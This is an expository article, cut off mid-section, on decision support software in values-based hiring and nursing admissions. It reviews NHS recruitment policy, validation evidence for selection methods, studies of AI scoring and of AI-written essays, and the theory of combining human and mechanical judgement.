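# Decision support tools in values-based hiring and admissions, and how to test them in real selection rounds

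## What values-based selection is and where a tool enters it

Values-based selection means choosing people for what they care about and how they act on it, as well as for their skill and experience. Hospitals use it to hire care assistants, universities to admit student nurses, and fellowship programmes to find people committed to a mission. Some selectors (recruiters, admissions officers, interviewers and panel members) now use a decision support tool, which is software that gives them a score, ranking, summary, recommendation or interview record but leaves the final decision to them.

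The best documented case is recruitment for care work in England, usually called values-based recruitment. It started as a safeguard against abuse. *Safer Recruitment?*, a paper on vetting people who work with children, recounts that the government set up an inquiry into how children's homes chose their staff after a court convicted Frank Beck, who had abused children in Leicestershire. The Warner report followed in 1992. Warner wanted employers to hold preliminary interviews with everyone shortlisted for a post in a children's home, to get "a fuller picture of the character and attitudes" of each (quoted by the training provider Creative Education, 2021). In a training video for Social Care Wales, the consultant Kerry Cleary says she joined the children's charity NSPCC in 2002 to develop a way of recruiting for values. In 2004 she took part in the Bichard inquiry into the murders that Ian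 Huntley, a school caretaker, committed in Soham. The inquiry identified failings in recruitment and vetting, and Cleary went on to work with the Department for Education on values-based training for schools.

The National Health Service (NHS) took up the idea for a different reason. It wanted to improve the standard of care, according to *Values-Based Recruitment*, an overview from IMPACT, the UK centre for putting evidence to use in adult social care. In 2013, the Francis Inquiry reported on poor care at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust and stressed how much the values and behaviour of staff matter to patients. Health Education England, then responsible for training NHS staff, responded with a national programme. Health Education England's *Values Based Recruitment Framework* (2016) defines the approach as attracting and selecting people whose values and behaviours align with those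 of the NHS Constitution, the document that sets out the service's principles. The framework also cautions that Francis thought one of the main causes was institutional and cultural, and that hiring affects such causes only slowly.

Since 1 April 2015, every university that runs NHS-funded training programmes in England has had to assess applicants for these values, alongside aptitude and skills. NHS employers are only encouraged to do the same. The duty on universities remains in NHS England's *NHS Education Funding Agreement main body terms* (2024), where it covers students who are not already employees.

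Adult social care has followed, and organisations in all four nations of the UK have written toolkits for values-based recruitment. The term is widely used but still unclear. In 2022 care managers, staff and people who receive care met in local groups to discuss it, and IMPACT's *Action to understand and support Values-Based Recruitment in Social Care* (2023) reports that some of them found it a buzzword that meant something different to each person.

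### Whose values

The word "values" causes some of the confusion because it can refer to the applicant's values, which selectors assess, or to the selectors' own, which they apply whenever they decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

Health Education England describes values as "motivational goals that influence behaviour" and separates them from personality. Personality covers behaviour that comes naturally, while acting on a value takes effort and choice. A shy nurse, for example, may still make herself sit down with a frightened patient. The NHS Constitution lists the values to look for: working together for patients, respect and dignity, commitment to quality of care, compassion, improving lives, and the principle that everyone counts. Selectors cannot observe these values directly, so they infer them from what an applicant writes, answers or does in a role play, and only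 validation studies can show how good those inferences are.

Even with a list of values, an organisation still has to decide what standard applicants must meet. IMPACT found uncertainty over whether employers should hire people who share the organisation's values or people who can understand those values and work with them. For example, a care home run by a religious order might have an applicant with no faith who would gladly take residents to chapel every morning. She would fail if the order requires staff to share its beliefs, but pass if it only requires them to respect those beliefs. Someone has to choose between these standards before anyone can write a scoring guide or use software to score applicants against it.

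The selectors' own values enter the decision through the weights given to each score. For example, two applicants for a nursing course are scored from 0 to 10 on compassion and numerical reasoning. Applicant A scores 8 for compassion and 5 for reasoning, and Applicant B scores 5 and 9. If compassion has weight *w* and reasoning has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*, and B's is 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*. B leads by 7.0 to 6.5 at equal weights, but A leads by 6.8 to 6.6 at *w* = 0.6. The order changes at *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57.

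Research can only partly determine the right weight for each score. A study might show which of the two scores better predicts a later outcome, but somebody must first choose that outcome, such as patients' accounts of kindness, drug errors, exam passes or years in the profession. A weighting that works well for one outcome may work badly for another, and more data about applicants won't settle which outcome matters most. Health Education England's *Choosing a selection method for Values Based Recruitment* therefore sets no universal weight. It lets recruiters weight values and skills equally, or by their importance to the role, and says they should agree on the weights while designing the process.

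Setting a cut-off also requires a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse. A stricter attitude interview for jobs in children's homes will turn away more unsuitable people, but also more suitable ones. Camden Council acknowledges in *The Warner Interview* that some people feared Warner's informal interviews would lead to unfair discrimination, but it favours caution because the children are so vulnerable. A fellowship programme that gives small grants might reasonably accept more doubtful applicants, since a wasted grant does little harm.

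Some selection decisions are not a matter of taste. An applicant without the required qualification is ineligible regardless of anyone's values, and an applicant who beats another on every relevant criterion should rank higher. Applicants are harder to compare when each is better in some respects and worse in others, as is the case for many applicants near the cut-off in a competitive round.

### From eligibility check to offer

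Suppose a university will receive 900 applications for 80 places on a nursing course. Much of the selection work comes before the first one arrives. Health Education England recommends starting with a role analysis, in which someone observes and interviews people who do the job and bases the selection criteria on the findings. Patients may also take part in selection, as at the University of Huddersfield, where people who use care services assess applicants alongside academic and clinical staff. Software adds little at this stage, but the designer of a tool will later have to decide anything the selectors leave unsettled.

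The round opens with an eligibility check. NHS England requires universities to confirm, among other things, that students meet the minimum entry requirements and have genuine qualifications. An **eligibility filter** compares the entries on a form with such rules and drops the applications that fail. Values play little part at this stage, and most of the answers are plainly right or wrong. The errors are mundane, such as a form having no box for a foreign certificate, but they can end an application before anyone has looked at it.

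The next stage is screening. One established method is the situational judgement test, which describes a work situation and asks which responses are best. Software can mark it because its developers fix the scoring key beforehand. Personal statements are harder to mark because they have no key, but a tool can produce a **rubric score with quoted evidence**. A rubric describes what an answer must contain to earn each mark. The software might give a statement 4 out of 5 for compassion and quote the two sentences in which the applicant describes caring for a grandfather with dementia. A selector can check in seconds whether the applicant wrote those sentences and whether they fit the rubric's description of a 4. The quotation does not help the selector check whether the applicant actually provided that care.

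The university can interview perhaps 200 people, so it needs a shortlist. A **ranking** puts the applicants in order, which shows selectors where to begin reading and, in practice, where to stop. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes one in commercial use at Jobindex, the largest job portal in Denmark. When a recruiter opens a vacancy, the screen first shows a list of recommended candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The software computes a match score from the text of the advertisement and each CV, and lists the highest scorers. Recruiters may work through the list or skip it and search by hand. Jobindex does not score values such as compassion, but a ranking by values would work in the same way. A ranking that draws on several criteria also needs weights, and choosing them is a value judgement that a selector who sees only the finished order does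 not see.

A tool can instead flag each application as **pass, fail or review**, using two cut-off scores. Applications above the upper cut-off pass, those below the lower one fail, and a person reads those in between. Moving the cut-offs further apart gives people more applications to read. The university also has to decide whether anyone will read the failed applications, which matters more to applicants than exactly where either cut-off is set.

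Before the interviews, a panel may receive a **summary** of each application. This saves reading time, but what the summary leaves out can affect the interview. That effect can be easy to miss because a summary contains no score. A panel that reads one paragraph about an applicant's exam results and half a sentence about her three years as a carer will probably ask her about exams.

Health Education England makes the interview the core of the assessment. It expects universities to interview each applicant individually and face to face, in a structured format with the same or very similar questions and the same scoring criteria for everyone. Universities may run this as a multiple mini-interview, a series of short stations with a different assessor at each. Probing makes an interview values-based. The interviewer asks for an example of past behaviour, then follows up to find out what the applicant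 thought important. Software can transcribe the interview or propose scores. It can also conduct an **automated interview**, in which the applicant talks or types to a program, or records video answers for it to score. The framework's wording would allow an automated interview before the meeting with a person but not in place of it, though employers outside the framework have more freedom.

At the end, the panel combines the evidence it has gathered and makes offers. A tool can add up the scores using the agreed weights, recommend a decision, or flag wide disagreement between two interviewers about the same person. It can also draft the feedback that unsuccessful applicants may request. Some checks, such as criminal records and occupational health, still have to be completed before the student starts.

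### Who decides, and what it means to follow a tool

A university that bought all of these products could still truthfully report that people make its final decisions. How much that means depends on where in the selection process people are involved. NHS AI Lab's *Recruitment shortlisting with the NHS England London Talent team* surveyed options ranging from chatbots and CV screening to automated decision-making and decision support. The project then planned to train and test a model on applications for vacancies that had already closed.

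Kaya and Bogers adopt a three-part distinction from earlier work on human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in every decision. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes, as in a collision detection system that has to act faster than people can react. All three can occur in a single selection round. On the nursing course, a human is in the loop when an admissions tutor reads an applicant's file and makes the decision. The human is on the loop if the software rejects low scorers and the tutor inspects a sample of them each Friday. The human is out of the loop when the eligibility filter rejects an applicant whose file nobody has seen, even though the admissions team makes every offer.

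When a person does decide, she can go along with the tool or against it. A satnav shows the possibilities well enough:

- An **override** is a decision against the recommendation. The satnav directs a driver left and she turns right, whether for a good reason or a bad one.
- **Automation bias** means following the output when other available information shows it to be wrong. A driver passes a sign saying that the bridge is closed, keeps to the route on the screen, and ends up at the barrier.
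- **Algorithm aversion** means discounting the advice even where following it would give better results. After one bad detour a commuter switches the satnav off for good and goes back to his usual road, which is slower on most days.
- **Appropriate reliance** means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A visitor follows the satnav through a town she does not know and ignores it at the flooded underpass.

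Overriding describes only what a selector does, so anyone with the records can count how often it happens. The other three terms presuppose a right answer, which a selector, unlike a driver who reaches the destination, often never learns. Some mistakes are still clear. If a tool credits an applicant with a sentence she never wrote, and a selector who has her statement open accepts the score anyway, that is automation bias. But suppose the tool ranks Applicant A above Applicant B because its designer set the weight on compassion at 0.6, and a selector who cares more about numerical reasoning picks B. He has overridden the tool, but calling that an error would require showing that the university had agreed on 0.6 before the round began.

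## Validation studies of how well values can be judged

A tool cannot support a judgement that nobody can make reliably, so it matters how well people judge values without one. Researchers usually report two figures for a selection method. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the consistency of its scores, for example whether two interviewers give the same applicant similar marks. Predictive validity is the correlation between a selection score and a later outcome, such as job performance. The better methods reach correlations of about 0.3. If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves, an applicant in the top half at selection has about a 60% chance of being in the top half later, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

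Low reliability limits validity. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so an interview with a reliability of 0.3 could have a correlation of at most about 0.55. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however, since a panel measuring applicants' height would agree almost perfectly, but height is not a measure of compassion.

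Much of the evidence on human methods comes from Health Education England's *Evaluation of Values Based Recruitment (VBR) in the NHS* (2014), a literature review that grades each method's reliability and validity as low, moderate or high. Work Psychology Group, a company that designs selection tests, wrote the review. The reliability figures below for multiple mini-interviews and for situational judgement tests with fixed answers come from *The validity of a behavioural multiple-mini-interview within an assessment centre* (2014). The correlations for situational judgement tests come from *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education* (MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues, 2026). The other figures and grades are from the Health Education England review.

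| Method | How selectors score it | Reliability | Predictive validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Trained interviewers ask everyone the same questions and rate the answers against a guide | 0.27 to 0.38 between interviewers at medical schools | Moderate |
| Multiple mini-interview | A different assessor rates the applicant at each station, and selectors combine the ratings | 0.65 to 0.81, most often about 0.7 | Moderate |
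| Situational judgement test, fixed answers | Software compares the applicant's choices with a key that experts agreed | 0.80 to 0.83 for 50 questions | 0.32 |
| Situational judgement test, open answers | Trained raters mark written or recorded answers | No pooled figure | 0.22 |
| Personality test | Software adds up the applicant's ratings of herself | High | 0.23 for conscientiousness |
| Personal statement | Readers mark it, often without an agreed scheme | Low | Low |

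### What the methods measure

Interviewers can ask about past behaviour or an imagined situation, such as a patient who refuses to wash. Health Education England concludes that structured interviews predict job performance, while unstructured ones predict it poorly.

It is much less clear that structured interviews work by picking up values. There is little evidence that interviews in general measure the qualities their designers intended, though interviews built around a single quality do better. Interviewers also favour people like themselves. In selection for postgraduate medical training, they gave higher ratings to candidates whose personality scores were similar to their own. An interviewer could easily mistake this similarity for shared values.

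The multiple mini-interview deals with inconsistent interviewers by averaging over many of them. If one station has reliability *r*, then *k* similar stations together have reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Nine stations with a reliability of 0.2 each would have a combined reliability of 0.69. Cutting the circuit to three stations would lower this to 0.43. Mini-interviews are typically more reliable and valid than panel interviews, according to Griffin, Auton and colleagues (2018) in *Multiple mini interviews*, but few researchers have asked whether different universities' circuits measure the same qualities.

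In one Health Education England example of a situational judgement test with fixed answers, a doctor tells a patient that he needs blood tests to rule out a terminal disease, then leaves him alone with a medical student. The applicant rates several things the student might say, such as offering to pass on the patient's worries or telling him that he probably won't die. *Evaluating the validity of an integrity-based situational judgement test* (Husbands, Rodgerson and colleagues, 2015) describes an integrity test of this kind, with ten scenarios based on interviews with academic and clinical staff.

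A good score shows that the applicant knows what experts would do, but she may not do it herself at the end of a night shift. Health Education England accepts that these tests measure awareness of effective behaviour rather than ethical values as such. That awareness is still somewhat correlated with later performance. Webster and colleagues pooled 26 studies to get the correlation of 0.32 in the table, and the individual correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.72.

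MacIntosh and colleagues pooled 100 correlations from 27 studies of open-answer tests. The average correlation was 0.32 where the outcome mostly reflected interpersonal or professional skills, and 0.17 where it was largely academic or technical. This is the expected pattern if the tests measure something personal. But 41 of the 100 outcomes were other selection scores, such as an interview in the same admissions round, and a correlation between two selection scores is weak evidence of how applicants will behave on a ward. Only 17 outcomes were workplace evaluations, and seven were measures of behaviour or professionalism. MacIntosh works for Acuity Insights, which sells Casper, an open-answer test that more than a million applicants have taken.

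Personality tests predict some things well enough to be useful, but the results depend heavily on the job. Dependability, one part of conscientiousness, correlates at 0.18 with performance in sales and at 0.03 in management. Among medical students, conscientiousness was associated with better pre-clinical exam results but worse clinical skills. Both findings concern personality, which Health Education England treats as separate from values.

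Fiona Patterson and colleagues, in a review cited by MacIntosh and colleagues, put personal statements and references among the least effective selection tools. Health Education England's *Summary of the evidence base for Values Based Recruitment* calls application forms that include personal statements ineffective for values-based recruitment, although most programmes use these forms for screening. Patterson directs the company that wrote Health Education England's 2014 review, so the two findings are not fully independent.

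### Faking, coaching and later conduct

Applicants have a reason to give the answers they think selectors want. In laboratory studies, people told to fake a personality test can raise or lower their scores. Real applicants also distort their answers, but Health Education England reports that this may have little effect on the test's overall correlation with performance. Applicants fake less when they are warned that the test can detect faking.

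A correlation over the whole group can hide unfairness at the cut-off, where a few exaggerated answers may push an honest applicant off the shortlist. Health Education England describes a study of 307 student nurses in which Rankin (2013) found that scores on an emotional intelligence questionnaire predicted performance in clinical practice and whether students stayed on the course. But Rankin had told the students that their answers would not affect selection. Rankin argued that if the answers had counted, rejecting someone for a low score could have penalised an applicant for answering honestly.

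Coaching raises a similar problem. Health Education England rates personal statements and unstructured interviews as highly susceptible to coaching, structured interviews as moderately susceptible, and situational judgement tests as somewhat less so. Companies were supplying model answers to application form questions long before chatbots existed.

Even an applicant who describes her values honestly may not act on them. People hold many values and rank them, and the ranking only shows when two conflict. Health Education England gives the example of a man who cares about his relationships but cares more about pleasure. If his brother asked for help moving house on a day when he could play golf, he would probably play golf. Yet he could truthfully say in an interview that family matters to him. Knowledge, skill and the situation also affect what people do, and their values can change when they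 join a new organisation.

Researchers have seldom followed applicants long enough to measure how much this matters. In 2014 Health Education England could find no research on how well nursing applicants' performance at selection predicted their later competence and behaviour. According to *Systematic review of specialist selection methods with implications for diversity* (2021), research on medical selection has relied too heavily on retrospective studies and has favoured reliable indicators over valid ones.

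### When software agrees with human raters

Many studies of machine scoring have the same weakness, because they test only whether software gives the same marks as people. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) used 1,001 answers from online mini-interviews for university healthcare courses. Applicants had explained, for example, how they would console a grieving friend or support a vulnerable person in front of impatient customers. Human assessors had rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several soft skills.

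An early attempt failed because the software grouped sentences by topic, so it put moving towards the friend with walking away because both are about distance. The best method used a language model to tidy the transcript and then scored nine criteria one at a time. Each prompt included examples of a weak, a middling and a strong answer. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Large differences count for more than small ones. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached about 0.62, while GPT-5 reached 0.43. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Every model did worst on the scene with the customers, which involved the most people.

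Results for essays are similar. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had a language model score seven qualities, including leadership and commitment to public service, in essays for an American master's programme in public policy. They then weighted the scores to match ratings by five admissions officers, and the combined score correlated with those ratings at 0.70.

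In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had medium-sized language models score 142 applications for Swedish medical research fellowships from 1994. The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average and 0.33 at best, about half the correlation between one reviewer and another. The reviewers had judged research questions, methods and competence, so the study did not test how well models can judge values. Purdue University has used language models to help score about 1,200 statements of purpose for a summer research fellowship, as Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026) describe in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*.

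None of these figures measures predictive validity. Suppose a tool's scores correlate at 0.6 with an interviewer's, and the interviewer's correlate at 0.3 with kindness to patients five years later. The tool's own correlation with kindness could mathematically lie anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94. Even if the tool's correlation with the interviewer were 0.9, the range would be −0.15 to 0.69. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but the agreement figure alone cannot rule them out. The agreement could come from the part of the interviewer's judgement that predicts kindness, or from something else, such as a preference for long answers.

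The Swedish fellowships show that human scores can be a badly flawed standard. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold found that women in this same set of applications had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that matched those reviewers perfectly would have reproduced their sex bias.

A model can infer an applicant's sex or income without being given either. Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020), in *AI and Holistic Review*, studied 283,676 admissions essays by Latinx applicants to an American public university system. Simple programs used the essays to infer the writer's gender with a top accuracy of 79%, and whether household income was above the median with a top accuracy of 74%. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 58% of the time for gender and 50% for income. An essay score can therefore reflect an applicant's background, whether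 a person or a machine assigns it.

### Recruiters and software score the same interviews

To compare human and machine judgement fairly, researchers need scores from both for the same people and an outcome that neither of them produced. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, obtained both in an experiment with real job applicants. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States from April 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They then randomly assigned the applicants to one of three next steps:

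- 2,535 received an invitation to an asynchronous interview, in which they would record answers to questions on a screen with no interviewer present. Half of the design used video and half audio, and the invitation said whether AI or the hiring team would assess the answers.
- 94 received an invitation to a live interview on Zoom, with the same questions.
- 667 formed a control group and only had to click a link to say that they were still interested.

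In the control group, 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% for live interviews and 40% for asynchronous ones. The asynchronous format cut continuation by 45 percentage points, or about 53%, relative to the control group. Some of that drop must come from the work of doing any interview, since the control group only had to click. The comparison with live interviews is closer to an employer's real choice, though it rests on a small group. Video put off more people than audio. Telling applicants that AI would assess them lowered continuation by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

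Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those whose CVs scored in the top 10%, 92% of the control group continued, compared with only 44% of those with an asynchronous interview. Men and women continued equally often in the control group, but women in the asynchronous group were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish. In a separate experiment with 606 people who said they would apply for such jobs, those who imagined an asynchronous invitation thought that more applicants had been invited and that the process was less fair. The dropouts matter to values-based employers because even the best scoring tool can't recover applicants who leave before scoring starts.

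Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the 1,019 completed interviews in the main analysis, using the same scale and criteria. The questions covered qualities such as composure and dependability, and one asked about a time when the applicant "did what was right, even though there were easier options". The AI was given only transcripts. It used an older kind of language model with a scoring system trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. The recruiters agreed with one another fairly well (a correlation of 0.66 on a sample of 100 applicants), but their scores correlated with the AI's at only 0.43.

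This disagreement changed who would have made a shortlist. Women made up about 52% of the AI's top quarter and 37% of the recruiters'. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minority applicants made up 37% of the AI's top quarter and 30% of the recruiters'. Avery and colleagues also report a gap of more than 10 points for women in the top 10%, but so many of the recruiters' scores tied that the same people filled their top 10% and their top quarter. The researchers then looked for a later outcome, because a more balanced shortlist is not necessarily more accurate.

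A year after the applications, Avery and colleagues found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn and checked whether each had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and how senior their latest job was. They could therefore measure outcomes even for applicants who weren't hired through the experiment, whereas employers usually see outcomes only for the people they choose. They conclude that AI scores were generally at least twice as predictive as human scores. The table gives the change in the chance of each outcome when a score rises by one standard deviation, with each score tested separately.

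| Outcome after 12 months | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| From unemployed to employed | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

The AI's advantage is promising but less certain than "twice as predictive" suggests. For a new job or role, the ratio is slightly under two. With both scores in the same model, the AI's lead on the two preregistered outcomes was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The lead was clearer for seniority, which was not preregistered. Both scores also explained little of the variation in outcomes. The AI's score explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role (a correlation of 0.14), and the recruiters' explained 0.6% (0.08).

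Avery and colleagues suggest several reasons why the recruiters performed worse. Recruiters seemed to form an impression from the first answer and keep it. Their scores for later questions correlated with the first at more than 0.80, compared with roughly 0.5 for the AI, and the later questions added little to their predictions. They also bunched their marks between 3 and 4 out of 5, and their scores became less predictive as the day went on. Employers could address some of these problems without buying software, for example by giving each question to a different interviewer, much as a mini-interview does.

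Career success is not a measure of values, because people find new jobs through skill, ambition, connections or luck. Some of the most valuable staff in a caring profession don't move at all, and a care assistant who stayed in the same role with the same residents all year would count as a failure on the "new job or role" measure. The experiment gives good reason to think that software can extract useful information from interviews that recruiters miss, but it doesn't show whether that information concerns compassion or integrity. Testing that would require outcomes such as patients' accounts of their care.

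### Applicants who write with AI

Written evidence was already weak, and applicants can now use AI to help write it. Isley and colleagues examined 7,462 applications to the public policy programme from 2020 to 2025. The programme banned generative AI from 2023 and required applicants to sign a statement that they had not used it. In 2025, 56% of applicants still submitted at least one essay that detection software classed as mainly AI-written. The figure was 69% for international applicants and 39% for domestic ones. The software flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms explain little of the rise.

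After ChatGPT arrived, the essays improved most in grammar, style and clarity. They improved less on a group of four qualities that were more substantive, including commitment to public service. There is no reason to think that applicants had become more committed, so a selector now learns less about an applicant from a polished paragraph on serving the public than she would have in 2020.

In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other details in the applicant's file. The gap grew to 2.6 points after further adjustment for essay quality. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of the gap, but admissions staff rated essays lower when they suspected AI use, even when the measured quality was the same.

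Staff were often wrong when they suspected that an essay was AI-written. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, they would identify the AI-written one about 70% of the time. Of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, the detection software classed about a third as something other than AI-written. A values score from such a reader partly reflects a guess about who wrote the essay, so an honest applicant with a smooth style can lose marks.

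Employers have met the same problem with cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online job platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing the letters. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) analyses the loss using the economic theory of signalling, in which a message is informative because it takes effort to send. A tailored letter used to show at least that the applicant cared enough to spend an evening writing it. A letter that a tool can write in seconds no longer shows this, even if every word is true.

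Work histories are harder to invent, but they are little help in judging school leavers who have never had a job. MacIntosh and colleagues favour tests in which applicants must reason in real time, especially under supervision. Supervision matters because an applicant taking an open-answer test alone at home can give the scenario to a chatbot too.

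## Theory on dividing judgement between a selector and a tool

By the end of a selection round, a panel may have an essay score, a test result and several interview ratings for each applicant, and someone has to turn them into a decision. Selectors can weigh all the information in their heads, which is called holistic judgement, or add up the ratings or scores by a fixed rule, which is called mechanical combination. Psychologists debated which works better long before software could score an essay, and much of the theory of decision support tools starts from that debate.

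### Holistic judgement against a fixed rule

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the dispute in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), asking whether an expert or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same information about a person and there are only a few possible outcomes. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells the argument and the evidence behind it. In the 1920s, for example, the sociologist Ernest Burgess checked the records of prisoners in Illinois for 21 factors that favoured parole, such as having held a job, and counted how many each man had. One of the 68 men with at least 16 factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess's count matched or beat two prison psychiatrists at predicting both who would break parole and who wouldn't.

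Meehl found in study after study that rules predicted as well as experts or better, and later reviewers agreed. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared experts with rules on 136 predictions. The rule was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%.

Meehl's claim is mostly about how people combine information, and much less about how they collect it. If a nursing panel interviews an applicant, rates her compassion from 0 to 10, and types the rating into a spreadsheet that computes the total, the combination is mechanical even though every rating came from a person.

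Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from the 17 studies closest to hiring and admissions. Each compared the two methods using similar information and the same kind of outcome. The table shows the average correlation with each outcome. A rule's weights usually predict a little less well for new applicants than for the people whose records produced them. The third column is for an employer that keeps refining the weights as data come in, and the last column is for one that reuses weights from a single sample.

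| Later outcome | Holistic judgement | Rule, refined weights | Rule, reused weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Career advancement | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rule's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than the experts', even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and, in many of the studies, had more information than the rule used. But on the stricter estimate, the rule has no advantage for two of the five outcomes. The evidence is also old and fairly limited. The earliest study dates from 1943, and the job performance figures come from nine samples. Experts sometimes predict better than the rule, as in a 1964 study of 38 students where faculty ratings correlated at 0.74 with later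 achievement and the rule at 0.54. None of the outcomes measured compassion or integrity, so the size of any advantage in predicting them is unknown.

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, a theory of judgement from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. If an expert has no special insight beyond the scores, her correlation with the outcome is the product of three numbers:

- how well the best possible rule predicts the outcome
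- how closely her usual weighting of the scores matches that rule
- how consistently she sticks to her usual weighting.

If the best rule reaches 0.44 and her matching and consistency are both 0.8, she reaches 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28. The two values of 0.8 are invented, but they show that two modest shortfalls are enough to produce the whole gap in job performance. A rule that copies an expert's own average weights usually predicts better than the expert, because the expert applies those weights inconsistently. An admissions tutor may give a lot of weight to caring experience in the morning and forget about it in the afternoon when she reads a brilliant essay, while the rule would give it the same weight all day.

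Recht accepts this evidence but argues that the contest favours the rule from the start, because Meehl judged predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 past applicants had identical scores and 70 of them finished the course. A forecaster gives each new applicant with those scores a probability *p* of finishing, and the penalty is (*p* − 1)² if the applicant finishes and *p*² if she doesn't. If the future resembles the past, a rule that forecasts 0.7 for everyone has an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible from the scores alone. A selector whose hunches lead her to forecast 0.9 for half the applicants and 0.5 for the rest averages 0.25 if the hunches are worthless. She can beat the rule only if she knows something that isn't in the scores. If her hunches are right, so that 90% of the first group and 50% of the second finish, her average penalty is 0.17.

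### Combining a tool's score with a selector's rating

A university need not choose between the tool and the selector, since it can average them. How much that helps depends on the weights. Suppose a tool's score correlates at 0.5 with applicants' suitability, a selector's own rating correlates at 0.3, and the two correlate at 0.2 with each other. Put both on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and give the tool weight *a* and the selector weight *b*. The total then correlates with suitability at

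(0.5*a* + 0.3*b*) / √(*a*² + *b*² + 0.4*ab*)

The numerator adds up what each part contributes. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total, in which 0.4 is twice the correlation between the two ratings. With equal weights, the formula gives 0.8 / √2.4 = 0.52. If the selector weights her own rating three times as heavily as the tool's, it gives 1.4 / √11.2 = 0.42, which is worse than using the tool alone.

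The best weight for each rating is its correlation minus the part that the other rating already covers. The tool gets 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44 and the selector gets 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. With these weights, the formula gives a combined correlation of 0.54. The selector's rating therefore helps even though it is much weaker than the tool's, but if she gives it more than 1.25 times the tool's weight, the combined correlation falls below the tool's own 0.5.

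Equal weights lose only 0.02 compared with the best weights, and they can be set without past data. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, found that even equal weights predict numerical outcomes better than expert intuition. A fellowship programme with 30 past fellows could not estimate precise weights, and it would lose little by using equal ones.

The result changes when the selector has information the tool lacks. Suppose she has spoken to people who worked with the applicants, which raises the correlation between her judgement and suitability to 0.5, while the overlap with the tool stays at 0.2.

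| Weights | Selector's rating correlates at 0.3 | Selector's rating correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best weights | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Equal weights | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Triple weight on the selector | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Selector only | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The same stubborn selector who did harm before now improves on the tool. The best weight for her rating also depends on how much it overlaps with the tool's score. If her rating correlates at 0.3 with suitability but at 0.6 with the tool's score, the best weight for it is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5, or zero. A second reading of the same essay for the same things may therefore add nothing, while a weaker source of new information can help. This is also a reason for selectors to write down their own rating before they see the tool's score, which they might otherwise partly copy.

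These weights apply to every applicant, but sometimes a selector learns something decisive about just one. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the 90%. In selection, the equivalent of the broken leg might be learning from a phone call that a reference belongs to a different applicant with the same name.

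Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but wanted to count how often they were right when they thought they had noticed one. Suppose a tool sorts 200 applicants into suitable and unsuitable and gets 140 right, and a selector overrides it for 20 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects a mistake or makes one. If 12 of the 20 correct a mistake, the total rises to 144. If the selector chooses the 20 at random, only about six will correct a mistake, and the total falls to about 132. Overrides therefore improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right.

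Kuncel and colleagues suggest some compromises that would let an employer keep this count. Selectors could start from the combined score, make only limited adjustments, and write down a reason for each. The count would still be incomplete, because employers rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

### Why reviewers stop checking

So far the selector has assessed every applicant herself. In practice she may see a recommendation first and then decide whether to look further. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models that decision.

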